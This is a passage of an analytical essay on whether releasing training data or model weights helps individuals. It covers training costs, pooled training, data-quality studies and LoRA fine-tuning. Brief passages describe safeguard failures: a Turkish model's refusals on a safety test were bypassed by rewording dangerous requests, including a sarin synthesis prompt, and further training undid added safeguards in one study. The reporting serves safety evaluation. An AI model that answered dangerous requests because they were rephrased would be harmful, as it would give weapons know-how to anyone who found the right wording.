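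The improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think, needed another 21 days on 224 chips. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, puts the cost of Olmo 3.1 at $2.75 million, but that figure leaves out this extra work. Olmo 3.1 Think scored 78.1% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, against 70.9% for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 32B. On GPQA, the difficult science questions, it scored 57.5% against 67.3%. Ai2 came close to a good open-weight model of the same size with about a sixth as many training tokens. Qwen3 is now an old model, and home users have moved on to better ones.

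Computation alone isn't enough to make a model good at mathematics and code. The Swiss AI Initiative trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb takes about six times as much computation as Olmo 3. In Ai2's tests of the two base models, Apertus scored 40 on mathematics and 23 on code, against 62 and 40 for Olmo. Marin, a 32-billion-parameter model from a Stanford project, scored 49 and 31. Ai2 chose the tests, and they don't measure the more than a thousand languages that Apertus covers, but the difference is still large, and Ai2's choice of data is probably part of the reason.

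The table compares the cost of these runs at $2.95 an hour. Hours in rows marked ≈ are estimates that assume each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Model | H100-hours | Rent | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat, record run | 13 | $39 | Simple chat with many mistakes |
| ufakzeka-1 | 17 | $49 | Basic Turkish conversation, no code |
| Agaram 2.5B | ≈ 530 | $1,600 | Good Tamil translation, few facts |
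| Pythia-1B | 816 | $2,400 | Continues text, useful for research |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.4 million | $4.1 million | Comparable to Qwen3 32B |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 million | $6.2 million | About level with OpenAI's o3-mini |
| Kimi K2.5 | ≈ 4.0 million | $12 million | Slightly behind GPT-5 |
| Apertus 70B | ≈ 4.4 million | $13 million | Many languages, weak at mathematics |

The hours for gpt-oss-120b come from *Buy versus Build an LLM*, and the comparisons with OpenAI's models use Epoch AI's capabilities index. In the table, a few thousand dollars buys a model that is good at one thing or useful for research, but the models that people would choose as general assistants start in the millions.

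Publishing more data doesn't close this gap. Interconnects reports that NVIDIA has released the vast majority of the data behind Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. Repeating the training would cost about $680,000 per trillion training tokens.

Intermediate checkpoints help much more, because they let people skip the expensive part of training. Ai2 published the weights of Olmo 3 at each stage, along with a 10-billion-token sample of the data for "midtraining", a short stage between pretraining and post-training that concentrates on subjects such as mathematics and code. At 7,700 tokens per second on each chip, a person could start from the pretrained weights of the 7-billion-parameter model and repeat midtraining on this sample in about 360 hours on one chip, for just over $1,000. They could change the data mixture and see how this affects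 a reasonably capable model. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release from the chip company AMD, with checkpoints from every major stage of a 16-billion-parameter model. This works only because the developer published weights as well as data.

### Weights as stored compute

These costs are the basis for a common argument that weights matter more than data. The computation needed to produce published weights has already been done, while anyone who wants to train a model on published data needs the chips to do it. Since individuals have very few chips, they gain more from the weights.

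RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) uses similar reasoning to explain why companies should guard weights especially closely. The weights are the product of costly data, computation and research, and a thief who obtains them can use the model without paying for any of these. The report mainly concerns spies and criminals, but an individual who downloads published weights saves the same costs.

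The saving exaggerates the benefit, though, because K2.5's $12 million is the cost of repeating its training, which no hobbyist would have paid. A better comparison is between using the 1.44 × 10²¹ operations in the example to train a new model that struggles with facts and using them to run K2.5, which is nearly as good as GPT-5. K2.5 has about 32 billion active parameters, so it could process about 22 billion tokens with that computation. Generating text uses chips much less efficiently than training does, so the true number might be a tenth of that, or a couple of billion tokens. Even so, for almost any practical purpose the person would choose to run K2.5.

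*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson et al., 2024) suggests that people with few chips do make this choice. It found that academic-only teams had become rarer in the most compute-intensive research, especially on large general-purpose models, and that academics had turned towards pretrained models released by companies. The study can't show that compute caused all of this, since companies also pay better and hire many of the same researchers. But the shift is what one would expect if weights were a substitute for chips that universities couldn't afford.

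In *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) accept that open releases let people inspect, reuse and extend a model. But they argue that this does little to spread power, because a few large companies still control the chips, much of the data and labour, and the means of reaching customers. Those companies can also benefit from outsiders' unpaid work on their models.

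In August 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that open models only partly address the concentration of economic power in AI because people still need compute to train and run them, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026). A month earlier, in a post for Anthropic, he had called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" that costs nothing beyond the compute to run them. Amodei has an interest in the question because Anthropic sells closed models, but his two remarks are consistent.

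Much of the disagreement seems to be about what "capability" means. Weights clearly help with what a person can do this week. They help much less if capability means having a say in which models exist next year, because the person still depends on a company such as Alibaba or Moonshot deciding to train another model and give it away. Data doesn't remove that dependence for an individual, although it might for a university consortium or a government with its own chips. One Swiss researcher in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey expected the country's universities to get 10,000 H100s through the Swiss AI Initiative, which later built Apertus.

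### Will training become cheap enough?

Compute may be only a temporary obstacle. In a post that Willison quotes, Karpathy calculated that the cost of training a GPT-2-level model had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, he attributes the drop to better chips, software, algorithms and data.

If the same rate held for much larger models, training a model like K2.5 would fit within a $2,500 budget in about nine years. A person who wants a model that capable can download K2.5 today, and much better weights will presumably be available by then.

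The rate may not hold for larger models, because GPT-2 is tiny and Karpathy's methods suit tiny models. Chip rental prices have also risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that chips to rent without a contract had sold out. The person with $2,500 therefore needs algorithms and data to improve faster than hardware prices rise.

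Some evidence suggests that they do at larger scales. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which scored 126 on Epoch AI's index in March 2023. Less than three years later, K2.5 scored 148 with about a quarter of the computation. It also scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI speculatively estimates used 86 times as much computation as K2.5. Some of this efficiency may come from other models through distillation, which can save a developer a lot of computation.

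Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why cheaper training doesn't necessarily help small actors to catch up. They separate two effects:

- The **access effect**: a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it.
- The **performance effect**: everyone gets better performance for the money they already spend, including the largest developers.

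If a new method makes training 2.5 times as efficient, the person with $2,500 can do what used to take $6,250, and a company with $100 million can do what used to take $250 million. The company still has 40,000 times as much to spend, so it will usually reach new abilities first. Individuals can do more than before (the access effect), but the best models also keep moving further ahead (the performance effect).

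How much this matters depends on the task. For some work, extra performance brings little benefit beyond a certain level, so the access effect eventually matters more. A translator of routine letters into Tamil, for example, may not need anything better than a slightly improved Agaram. But a programmer competing with others who use the best coding agents continues to benefit from better performance. Cheaper training will therefore make released data more useful to individuals, starting with narrow tasks, but it will also improve the models whose weights other people release.

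### Pooling computers over the internet

An individual's $2,500 buys very little compute, but many individuals together own a lot of chips. About 7,500 gaming cards running for 100 days could match the compute Moonshot used for K2.5. If hobbyists could combine their computers, the only thing they still lacked might be publicly released training data.

The main difficulty is communication. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step so they all make the same changes to the weights. For a 10-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per value, each computer would have to send about 20 GB per step. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would take over two hours to send that much, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

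The company Prime Intellect found a partial solution for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that it trained on a trillion tokens in late 2024. Each group of chips trained by itself for 100 steps before sharing its updates, with each shared value compressed to 8 bits. This cut traffic about 400-fold compared with sending 32-bit values at every step. Thirty contributors on three continents took part.

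That run showed that pooled training can work, but contributors supplied up to 14 machines at a time with eight H100s each, not gaming cards at home. By the rule of thumb, it took 6 × 10²² operations, which is 40 times as many as the $2,500 example and a hundredth as many as K2.5. Each machine also had to be big enough to train the whole model. With a trillion-parameter model, volunteers would have to split the weights among themselves and constantly exchange intermediate results, which home connections handle badly.

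Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the computation in the largest pooled training runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for the leading developers, but that the pooled runs were still about a thousand times smaller. At those rates the gap would close in about five years. I'd be surprised if it did, since the early growth started from almost nothing and each further step requires many more people to contribute expensive hardware.

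Even Prime Intellect, a company that specialises in pooled training, later got further by starting from someone else's weights than it had by starting from public data. For INTELLECT-2, it again pooled computers over the internet, but used them for reinforcement learning on the weights of Alibaba's QwQ-32B. For INTELLECT-3, it started from the weights of another Chinese open model, GLM-4.5-Air, and trained on a single cluster of 512 chips.

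### Using the data without training on it

Reading the data is much easier than training a model on it, which is where all these difficulties arise. The 6-trillion-token mixture behind Olmo 3 would be about 24 terabytes of plain text at four bytes per token. A home computer reading 200 megabytes a second could read it all in about a day and a half. Most people don't need to do this, because an organisation can build a searchable index once and let everybody use it over the internet, much as hosting companies run large models for people without the hardware.

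Ai2 lets users of Olmo trace parts of a model's answer to matching passages in the training data. If the model gives a suspicious date, for example, the user may be able to find a web page with the same mistake. A match doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer, since the same claim may appear in the training data in many forms, but it gives the user a lead to investigate. Users of K3 or Qwen can't trace answers this way.

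Search also helps people who don't want to build models. In 2023 the journalist Alex Reisner identified the titles in Books3, a collection of pirated books that was part of the Pile. The *Atlantic* then published a search page where authors could check whether the collection included their books. An author with access only to a model's weights could have asked the model to recite a chapter, but a refusal or a garbled answer would not have shown whether the book was in the training data.

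Training data can also reveal that a test result is misleading. An early version of Teke's Turkish model refused all 64 dangerous requests in a safety test. Teke then noticed that the test used the same template as the training examples. With new wording, the same model refused only 34. It would refuse when asked how to make the nerve agent sarin, but answer when asked to explain the synthesis step by step. Someone with only the weights could have found this weakness by trying enough phrasings, but someone with the data could also see why the score was misleading and what to change.

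A similar problem has affected research on reasoning. Some researchers found, surprisingly, that reinforcement learning improved models' math scores even when the rewards were wrong or random. One possible explanation, according to *Olmo 3*, is that the models had already seen the test questions during midtraining. Nobody outside the companies could properly check this for open-weight models whose training data was secret. Ai2 therefore published a version of Olmo for such experiments, with reinforcement-learning data that excludes anything overlapping with the earlier training stages. A student can now study the question knowing what the model was trained on, though the experiments still take some compute.

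Pretraining data can also improve a model's answers without further training. In a technique called retrieval, a program searches the text for passages relevant to a question and gives them to an existing model. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He et al., 2024) tested this with 1.4 trillion tokens and found that small models using the data beat larger models without it on tasks that depended heavily on knowledge. This suits home users well, because small models store few facts and disk space is much cheaper than graphics memory. Retrieval helps less with reasoning, and an index of that size is a large project for one person, so most people would do better to index only the few subjects they care about. They would also need a model to read the passages, and nearly all of them would have to download weights or pay for access to one.

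## Is data what really determines what a model can do?

Individuals can't rebuild a leading model from public data because they lack the computation, but computation doesn't explain why Apertus is so much worse at mathematics than Olmo 3. Apertus took about six times as much computation to train. Many researchers would attribute the difference to data. *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (Betker, 2023), a short blog post by James Betker of OpenAI, goes further and argues that the dataset is really what a model is.

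Betker trained many generative models and noticed that very different designs produced much the same output when trained on the same data for long enough. For example, large image generators built from convolutional networks produced the same images as those built from transformers. Betker concluded that the design, settings and training algorithm affect only how efficiently a developer can use computation to make a model imitate its data, so on this view the names "Claude" and "ChatGPT" refer to datasets.

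### Does the same data always give the same model?

The claim applies only if the model has enough weights and trains for long enough. Betker gave no measurements, but other people's experiments are relevant to both conditions.

Model size clearly matters. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of different sizes on the same 670 million tokens of raw web text, repeated many times. A model with a billion parameters predicted new text best, and one with 15 million was still behind after processing 100 billion tokens, counting repeats.

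A model's design also matters, at least to how much compute training takes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. An LSTM might eventually reach the same capability, as Betker's argument implies, but if its disadvantage keeps growing, testing this with a large model would be too expensive for anyone.

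*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) also provides a direct counterexample for cases where text is scarce. It limited training text to 200 million tokens but set no limit on computation. With the usual settings, models eventually got worse as they were made larger or trained on the text more times, because they were memorising it. Increasing weight decay, which keeps weights small and discourages memorisation, to 30 times its usual strength let larger models keep improving, towards an estimated loss of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the estimated limit to 3.27. The best combination of methods reached a loss that the usual recipe would have needed 5.17 times as much text to match.

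So the same dataset can lead to different models even with unlimited computation. Betker's claim is probably close to the truth for a well-funded developer with plenty of fresh text, as OpenAI was in 2023. A person with $2,500 doesn't have "enough weights and training time", so the claim doesn't apply to them.

### Same computation, different data

There is much better support for the weaker claim that, for a given amount of computation, the choice of training text makes a large difference. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by fixing the model design and training settings and changing only the text. It started from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and compared programs that filter out poor pages. For a 7-billion-parameter model, changing the filter moved the score from 35% to 44% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which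 guessing scores 25%. The best filter was a very simple classifier trained on well-chosen examples of good and bad text. Human ratings of text quality were a poor guide to which filter would work best.

The team then trained a model of the same size for longer on its best dataset. This model scored 64%, while Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% and took 6.6 times as much computation to train. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam and Chen (2025) later added a data-quality term to the Chinchilla formula, using experiments in which they deliberately corrupted the training text. They found that better data can substitute for a larger model.

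In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with newer datasets. They trained identical 3-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens from each of five collections. One was FineWeb-Edu, an influential collection of web pages selected for their educational value. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of the ten tests and the average for all ten.

| Training text | MMLU | School maths problems | Basic science (OpenBookQA) | Average of ten tests |
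|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 28.0 | 3.6 | 44.2 | 44.3 |
| Dolma 3 | 40.6 | 3.8 | 40.6 | 45.3 |
| Nemotron-CC | 36.3 | 2.6 | 40.3 | 45.7 |
| DCLM | 39.2 | 3.7 | 41.8 | 46.3 |
| CuraWeb | 47.2 | 8.2 | 43.9 | 48.1 |

MMLU scores differ by 19 points, but the averages differ by less than four. FineWeb-Edu came first in basic science and barely beat guessing on MMLU. Some of the MMLU gap may come from how soon each model learned to handle multiple-choice questions, which small models often do poorly on. Still, CuraWeb's lead over DCLM was about the same after a trillion tokens as after 200 billion, which suggests it wasn't just an early advantage. The researchers work for Meituan, which built CuraWeb, so they were judging their own product.

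Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, distinguish between data that gives a model a lasting lead by improving its final result and data that only gets it to the same result sooner. They argue that selecting or reweighting data can improve the final result only if the original training text differs from the text on which the model will be judged. When they judged a model on the same seven-part mixture it had trained on, five methods of reweighting the parts gave average perplexities (a measure of prediction error) between 19.66 and 20.17. Using equal parts gave 19.71, so no method beat it by more than the noise.

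Wang and colleagues also offer a way to predict which case applies that requires training only one ordinary model. The developer compares the model's error on the training text with its error on the target text, correcting for one text being naturally harder to predict. If a clear difference remains, better data selection might improve the final result. A difference near zero suggests that better selection would mostly save time, although the test can miss some mismatches.

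Filtering seems to matter most on small budgets. Mohri and colleagues compared raw web text with five filtered versions of it. Small models did better on filtered text, but large enough models, trained for long enough, did best on the raw text. The large models could even learn something from pages with the words in random order. The researchers estimate that for the full 240 trillion tokens, raw text would overtake text from one widely used filter at around 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far and about 700 million times what $2,500 buys, so filtering is certainly worthwhile for an individual.

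Some evidence points in the other direction. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that better data raised the accuracy of models that handle images and text by 15.6 percentage points at 2 billion parameters and 21.2 points at 4 billion. The paper comes from a company that sells data curation. All the models tested were also far below the size at which Mohri and colleagues expect filters to stop helping, so both results can be right.

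### How much of the fall in training costs is due to data?

Each year developers need less computation to reach a given level of performance, a trend usually called algorithmic progress. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) argues that better data has contributed far more to this trend than most changes to the algorithms.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh, describes an attempt to measure the effects of data and training recipes separately. The team took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy English tests, mostly multiple choice. In training runs of 10¹⁹ operations, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data was worth as much as 12 times the computation, while the same change in recipe was worth 3.7 times.

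Multiplying these figures would give a 44-fold improvement. But when the team measured both changes together, they found a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The two gains must partly overlap, so "three times as much from data" is a rough guide at best. The result also depends on the choice of tests. The Pile did worse than the 2019 dataset, probably because its scientific papers, code and legal opinions don't help much with easy questions in everyday English.

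Dwarkesh also warns that the recipes may look less important than they were, because many of their improvements kept very large training runs from breaking down, which doesn't help in a tiny run. Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues, who didn't test better data, could account for less than 100-fold algorithmic progress at small scale between 2012 and 2023, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. Most of the rest seems to come from a few changes that help more as computation increases.

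Epoch AI's Anson Ho thinks both explanations are partly right. Ho's best guess is that the computation needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, though the rate could plausibly be anywhere from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier, and its design isn't different enough to explain that. Better data could explain much of the gain, especially text written by stronger models. But some estimates meant to exclude models trained on such text still show very fast progress, and Ho isn't convinced that this explanation fits the numbers.

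These experiments are small enough for their results to apply to individuals training on a small budget. A run of 10¹⁹ operations takes about seven hours on one H100 and costs around $20. At that scale, training recipes have improved slowly and data has improved a lot, so people who train small models have probably gained more from published datasets than from published algorithms.

### Leaving a subject out

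Researchers can also test how much a model's abilities depend on its training data by removing a subject from that data before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with a hazardous area of biology to see whether it would make open-weight models safer. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter used a list of technical terms to remove 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage.

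The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense, but they scored close to chance on the removed subject when the test didn't show the possible answers side by side. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, perhaps because models can often guess from the wording of the options.

The gap also lasted when the researchers trained the models further on up to 300 million tokens about the missing subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted learning it more than ten times as long as models that had learned the subject and then had safeguards added. Further training on unrelated text quickly undid those safeguards but didn't restore the filtered knowledge. The researchers note that 300 million tokens is not very many, and they suspect that the harder part of filling such a gap would be finding good specialist text,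 since the collection they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, ran a similar experiment with medicine, a harmless subject. They removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as guessing on medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. It predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computation. With both methods, the gap grew as the models got larger, so more computation didn't make up for the missing text.

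Filters don't always work this well. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filtering can remove an entire scientific field but is much less effective against narrow topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. Models can also learn from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short quotations in English pages.

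With those exceptions, weights contain only what the model learned from its training data. If a developer left something out of that data, people who download the model can't recover it by running the model more or having it reason for longer. They may not know it is missing, because developers often don't say how much they filtered. But they can still supply the missing facts themselves. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well.

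### What happens when the text runs out?

If models depend so heavily on data, they might stop improving when developers run out of it. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. They expected developers to be using all of it between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if they trained models for unusually long. Fortune (2024) noted that the same group had previously predicted a shortage of good text by 2026, but pushed the date later as developers learned to make better use of existing data.

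Kim and colleagues estimate that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation spent on pretraining quadruples. After five years at those rates, developers would have about a thousand times the computation and 16% more text. A growing share of the new text also comes from AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that by August 2026 about one in four web pages open to crawlers contained text that AI had written or edited. It is still unclear how much this harms training.

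Developers can reread the same text, up to a point. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) separates the two quantities like this:

training tokens = unique tokens × number of passes

*q0* (2026) cites earlier work showing that repeated text is nearly as useful as new text for about four passes and then loses its value. Better training methods can get more from the same text, as in the experiment with 200 million tokens.

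Developers can also look beyond the public web. Elon Musk has claimed that AI has used up all human data, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has spoken of "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* replies that nearly all of today's models learned from the public web, which leaves out much of what people have written and recorded in private.

Some of the data that closed companies now buy is made to order. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, has had revenue of more than $1 billion. Part of the money goes on reinforcement-learning environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic marking. For example, an environment might contain a copy of a real program with a bug in it and tests that pass once the model has fixed it. So much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning that the public may never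 have seen the data that best explains what today's leading models can do.

None of this makes ordinary English text scarce for an individual, because text runs out only for people who can afford to train on all of it. At the November price of an H100, $2,500 is enough to train a model on about 56 billion tokens. The filtered dataset from *DataComp-LM*, which anyone can download, has 3.8 trillion, nearly 70 times as many.

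### Does it follow that publishing data empowers individuals?

The claim that data determines what a model learns is about training, and is usually made with computation held equal or assumed to be plentiful. It can be true even if the claim that publishing data empowers individuals is mostly false, because the second claim is about what a particular person can do once the files are available.

If Moonshot published all the text behind Kimi K2.5, a person with $2,500 could train a model of about 3 billion parameters on part of it. That model might not be much better than one trained on the good datasets already available, such as DCLM or CuraWeb. In the CuraWeb tests, moving from the best older dataset to CuraWeb raised the average score by 1.8 points, though Moonshot's text might raise it more.

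Even a very large improvement in data wouldn't make up for an individual's lack of computation. With the progress that Dwarkesh measured between 2019 and 2025, an individual can do with $2,500 what would have taken about $30,000 with the old data. Moonshot used about 4,000 times as much computation as $2,500 buys, and it also had good data. To catch up, an individual would need public text thousands of times as efficient as Moonshot's.

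Betker's argument even gives a reason to prefer weights. If a trained model closely approximates its dataset, someone who downloads the weights already has most of what they could gain from the data, without paying for training.

Publishing reinforcement learning environments might help individuals more than publishing another large collection of web text, but only if they also have the weights of a model that can already solve some of the tasks. Training in these environments also takes a lot of computation because the model has to attempt each task many times, so a small team could probably use only the simpler ones.

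The inference is much stronger where the existing weights are weak. A model can't have learned much about a subject or language that barely appears in its training text, so someone who publishes good text on that subject or in that language adds something that no downloadable weights contain. The public archive of protein structures is the best-known example outside language. Clean Tamil text, which the team behind Agaram struggled to find, would be an example within language.

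Individuals who are short of text can also have more computation than they can use, as rich laboratories do. By the usual rule of thumb, training a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens for 16 passes takes about four H100-hours, or $12. Training eight such models and averaging their predictions would cost less than $100, plus the cost of finding good settings. Kim and colleagues compressed a group of eight into a single small model that kept 83% of the benefit. A good specialist dataset can also be useful without being enormous. In another experiment, they continued training existing models on mathematical text, and their methods did better with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with 73 billion.

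Training data does have to suit the model's purpose. *UberWeb* (2026) reports on 3-billion-parameter models trained in several languages. Adding translations of randomly chosen English pages barely helped, while adding translations of carefully selected pages improved results by about 5%. Selecting data separately for each language worked best, but that requires people who know the language. Even specialists can get the selection wrong. *IKS-Instruct* (2026) describes a fine-tuning dataset on traditional Indian knowledge that its makers expanded to about 24,800 examples and then cut to 7,130. The smaller set looked cleaner, but a panel of judges gave the model trained on it a score of 6.12, compared with 6.39 for a model trained on an earlier, moderately sized version.

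Published data also lets people change what a model is trained on. In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that someone with only the weights can't remove Reddit content from the training data to see whether the model becomes safer, or keep one legal tradition out of a model meant for another. Individuals can afford experiments like these on small models. The smallest test in *DataComp-LM* takes 26 H100-hours, or about $77, and one with a 2.8-billion-parameter model takes 740 H100-hours, or just under $2,200. Li, Fang and colleagues found that the datasets that did best in the smallest test generally also did best with a 7-billion-parameter model (correlation 0.84).

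A careful amateur could therefore discover a better way to choose training text, and a company with more chips could use it to train a model that everyone can download. The discovery might not hold for the largest models, since Mohri and colleagues found that filters that helped small models hurt bigger ones.

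## How much data and compute does it take to adapt a released model?

Fine-tuning can greatly change a downloaded model for very little money. In one well-known case, fine-tuning on a thousand examples with about $20 of rented computing nearly doubled a model's score on competition mathematics. It works best when the model already has most of the ability the task needs.

### Training a small addition to the weights

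Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so it needs as much memory as any other training. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes 512 GB, the combined memory of sixteen RTX 5090s.

People with small budgets mostly use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead, a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, tested on models up to the size of GPT-3. Most of a model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. Suppose that one of them, *W*, has *d* rows and *k* columns. LoRA leaves *W* alone and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product has the same shape as *W*:

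*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

*B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r* is called the rank, and people usually keep it small. Training then goes like this:

1. The software freezes *W*, fills *A* with random numbers and fills *B* with zeros. *BA* is then zero, so the model starts out exactly as the developer released it.
2. The model reads an example, adding the output of *BA* to the output of *W* at each step, and predicts the next token.
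3. The training code adjusts *A* and *B* slightly to reduce the error, then moves on to the next example.
4. At the end, the user either saves *A* and *B* as a small file, called an adapter, or adds *BA* to *W* for good. The merged model runs as fast as the original.

For a weight matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA at rank *r* trains *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *dk*. With 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 16, that is 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 128 times fewer.

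The tradeoff is that LoRA can only make fairly simple changes. At rank 1, every row of *BA* is a multiple of the same row, and at rank 16, every row is a mixture of the same sixteen. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task needs only simple changes. In their tests on GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough, even though the full matrices had a rank of up to 12,288.

Freezing the weights saves memory because frozen weights need no gradients or running averages. For GPT-3, this cut the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 GB. The adapter took up 35 MB, which is small enough to share easily, and a person could store a hundred adapted versions in about 354 GB rather than 35 terabytes.

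LoRA saves less computation than memory. For each token, training takes six operations per weight. Two of them calculate how to change the weight, and LoRA skips nearly all of that work. With LoRA, fine-tuning the dense LLM-jp model on 10 million tokens would take about 14 minutes on a data-centre chip instead of 21.

### When is a small addition enough?

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using ranks from 1 to 512. The company sells a fine-tuning service, so it has an interest in the result. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning and reached the same final performance, but it needed adapters throughout the network to do so. Hu and colleagues had put adapters only in the attention layers, which compare tokens with one another, and this placement worked noticeably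 worse in the newer tests.

LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning when the dataset was too big for the adapter. A network can store roughly 2 bits per parameter, and memorising a typical training text takes roughly 1 bit per token, so an adapter can memorise about two tokens per parameter. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters, enough for roughly 6 million tokens, and a rank-16 adapter could hold nearly 100 million. Thinking Machines Lab notes that learning something useful from a text takes less capacity than memorising it. An individual's fine-tuning data will therefore usually fit, but a pretraining dataset of trillions of tokens is far too large.

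Reinforcement learning needs even less capacity, because the model learns only whether each attempt succeeded. In one experiment, a model tried about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each. At one bit per attempt, that is about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter has about ten times as many parameters, and it matched full fine-tuning.

Beginners can still get poor results by copying settings from full fine-tuning. LoRA worked best with adjustments about ten times larger than those used in full fine-tuning, and large batches of examples hurt its results more. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* explains how to repeat the experiments with free software, which spares people some trial and error.

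### Fine-tuning on one graphics card

Plain LoRA still keeps the frozen weights in memory at 16 bits each, or 64 GB for a 32-billion-parameter model. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reduced this memory use by storing the frozen weights in 4 bits. When the computer needs a matrix, it converts that matrix back to 16 bits, multiplies, and passes the error through to the adapter, which stays at 16 bits.

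Three further techniques help:

- Trained weights tend to cluster around zero in a bell curve, so QLoRA spaces its 16 allowed values to suit that shape.
- QLoRA also quantises the scales that go with each block of weights, saving about 3 GB in a 65-billion-parameter model.
- When the graphics card briefly runs out of memory, the software moves some of the training data for the adapter into ordinary RAM.

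Together these cut the memory for fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, which fits on one professional GPU. Fine-tuning a 33-billion-parameter model took less than 12 hours on a single consumer GPU. The adapter adds little to the memory total. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the frozen weights took 5,048 MB and the adapter 26 MB.

Dettmers and colleagues found no loss of quality compared with 16-bit fine-tuning, though most of their direct comparisons used models of 3 billion parameters or fewer. Their largest chatbot, Guanaco 65B, trained for 24 hours on one card and reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on a chatbot test, but that figure overstates its quality. The researchers warned that such tests were unreliable, and the ratings from their own tournament, which GPT-4 judged, imply that GPT-4 would have beaten Guanaco about 87% of the time.

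Someone who can run a 27-billion-parameter model on a gaming card can therefore probably fine-tune it on the same card, as long as the training examples are short. Long examples, such as pages of mathematical reasoning, need more memory, so renting a larger chip for a few hours may be easier.

### What can a thousand examples do?

In March 2023 a Stanford team released Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA that could follow instructions. The team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for less than $600 in all. Alpaca made many people realise how cheaply they could turn a base model into an assistant.

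Researchers soon found that they needed fewer than 52,000 examples. The smallest Guanaco model, also with 7 billion parameters, beat an Alpaca model nearly twice its size by more than 20 percentage points on the chatbot test. Dettmers and colleagues found that a dataset of 9,000 examples produced a better chatbot than one of 450,000.

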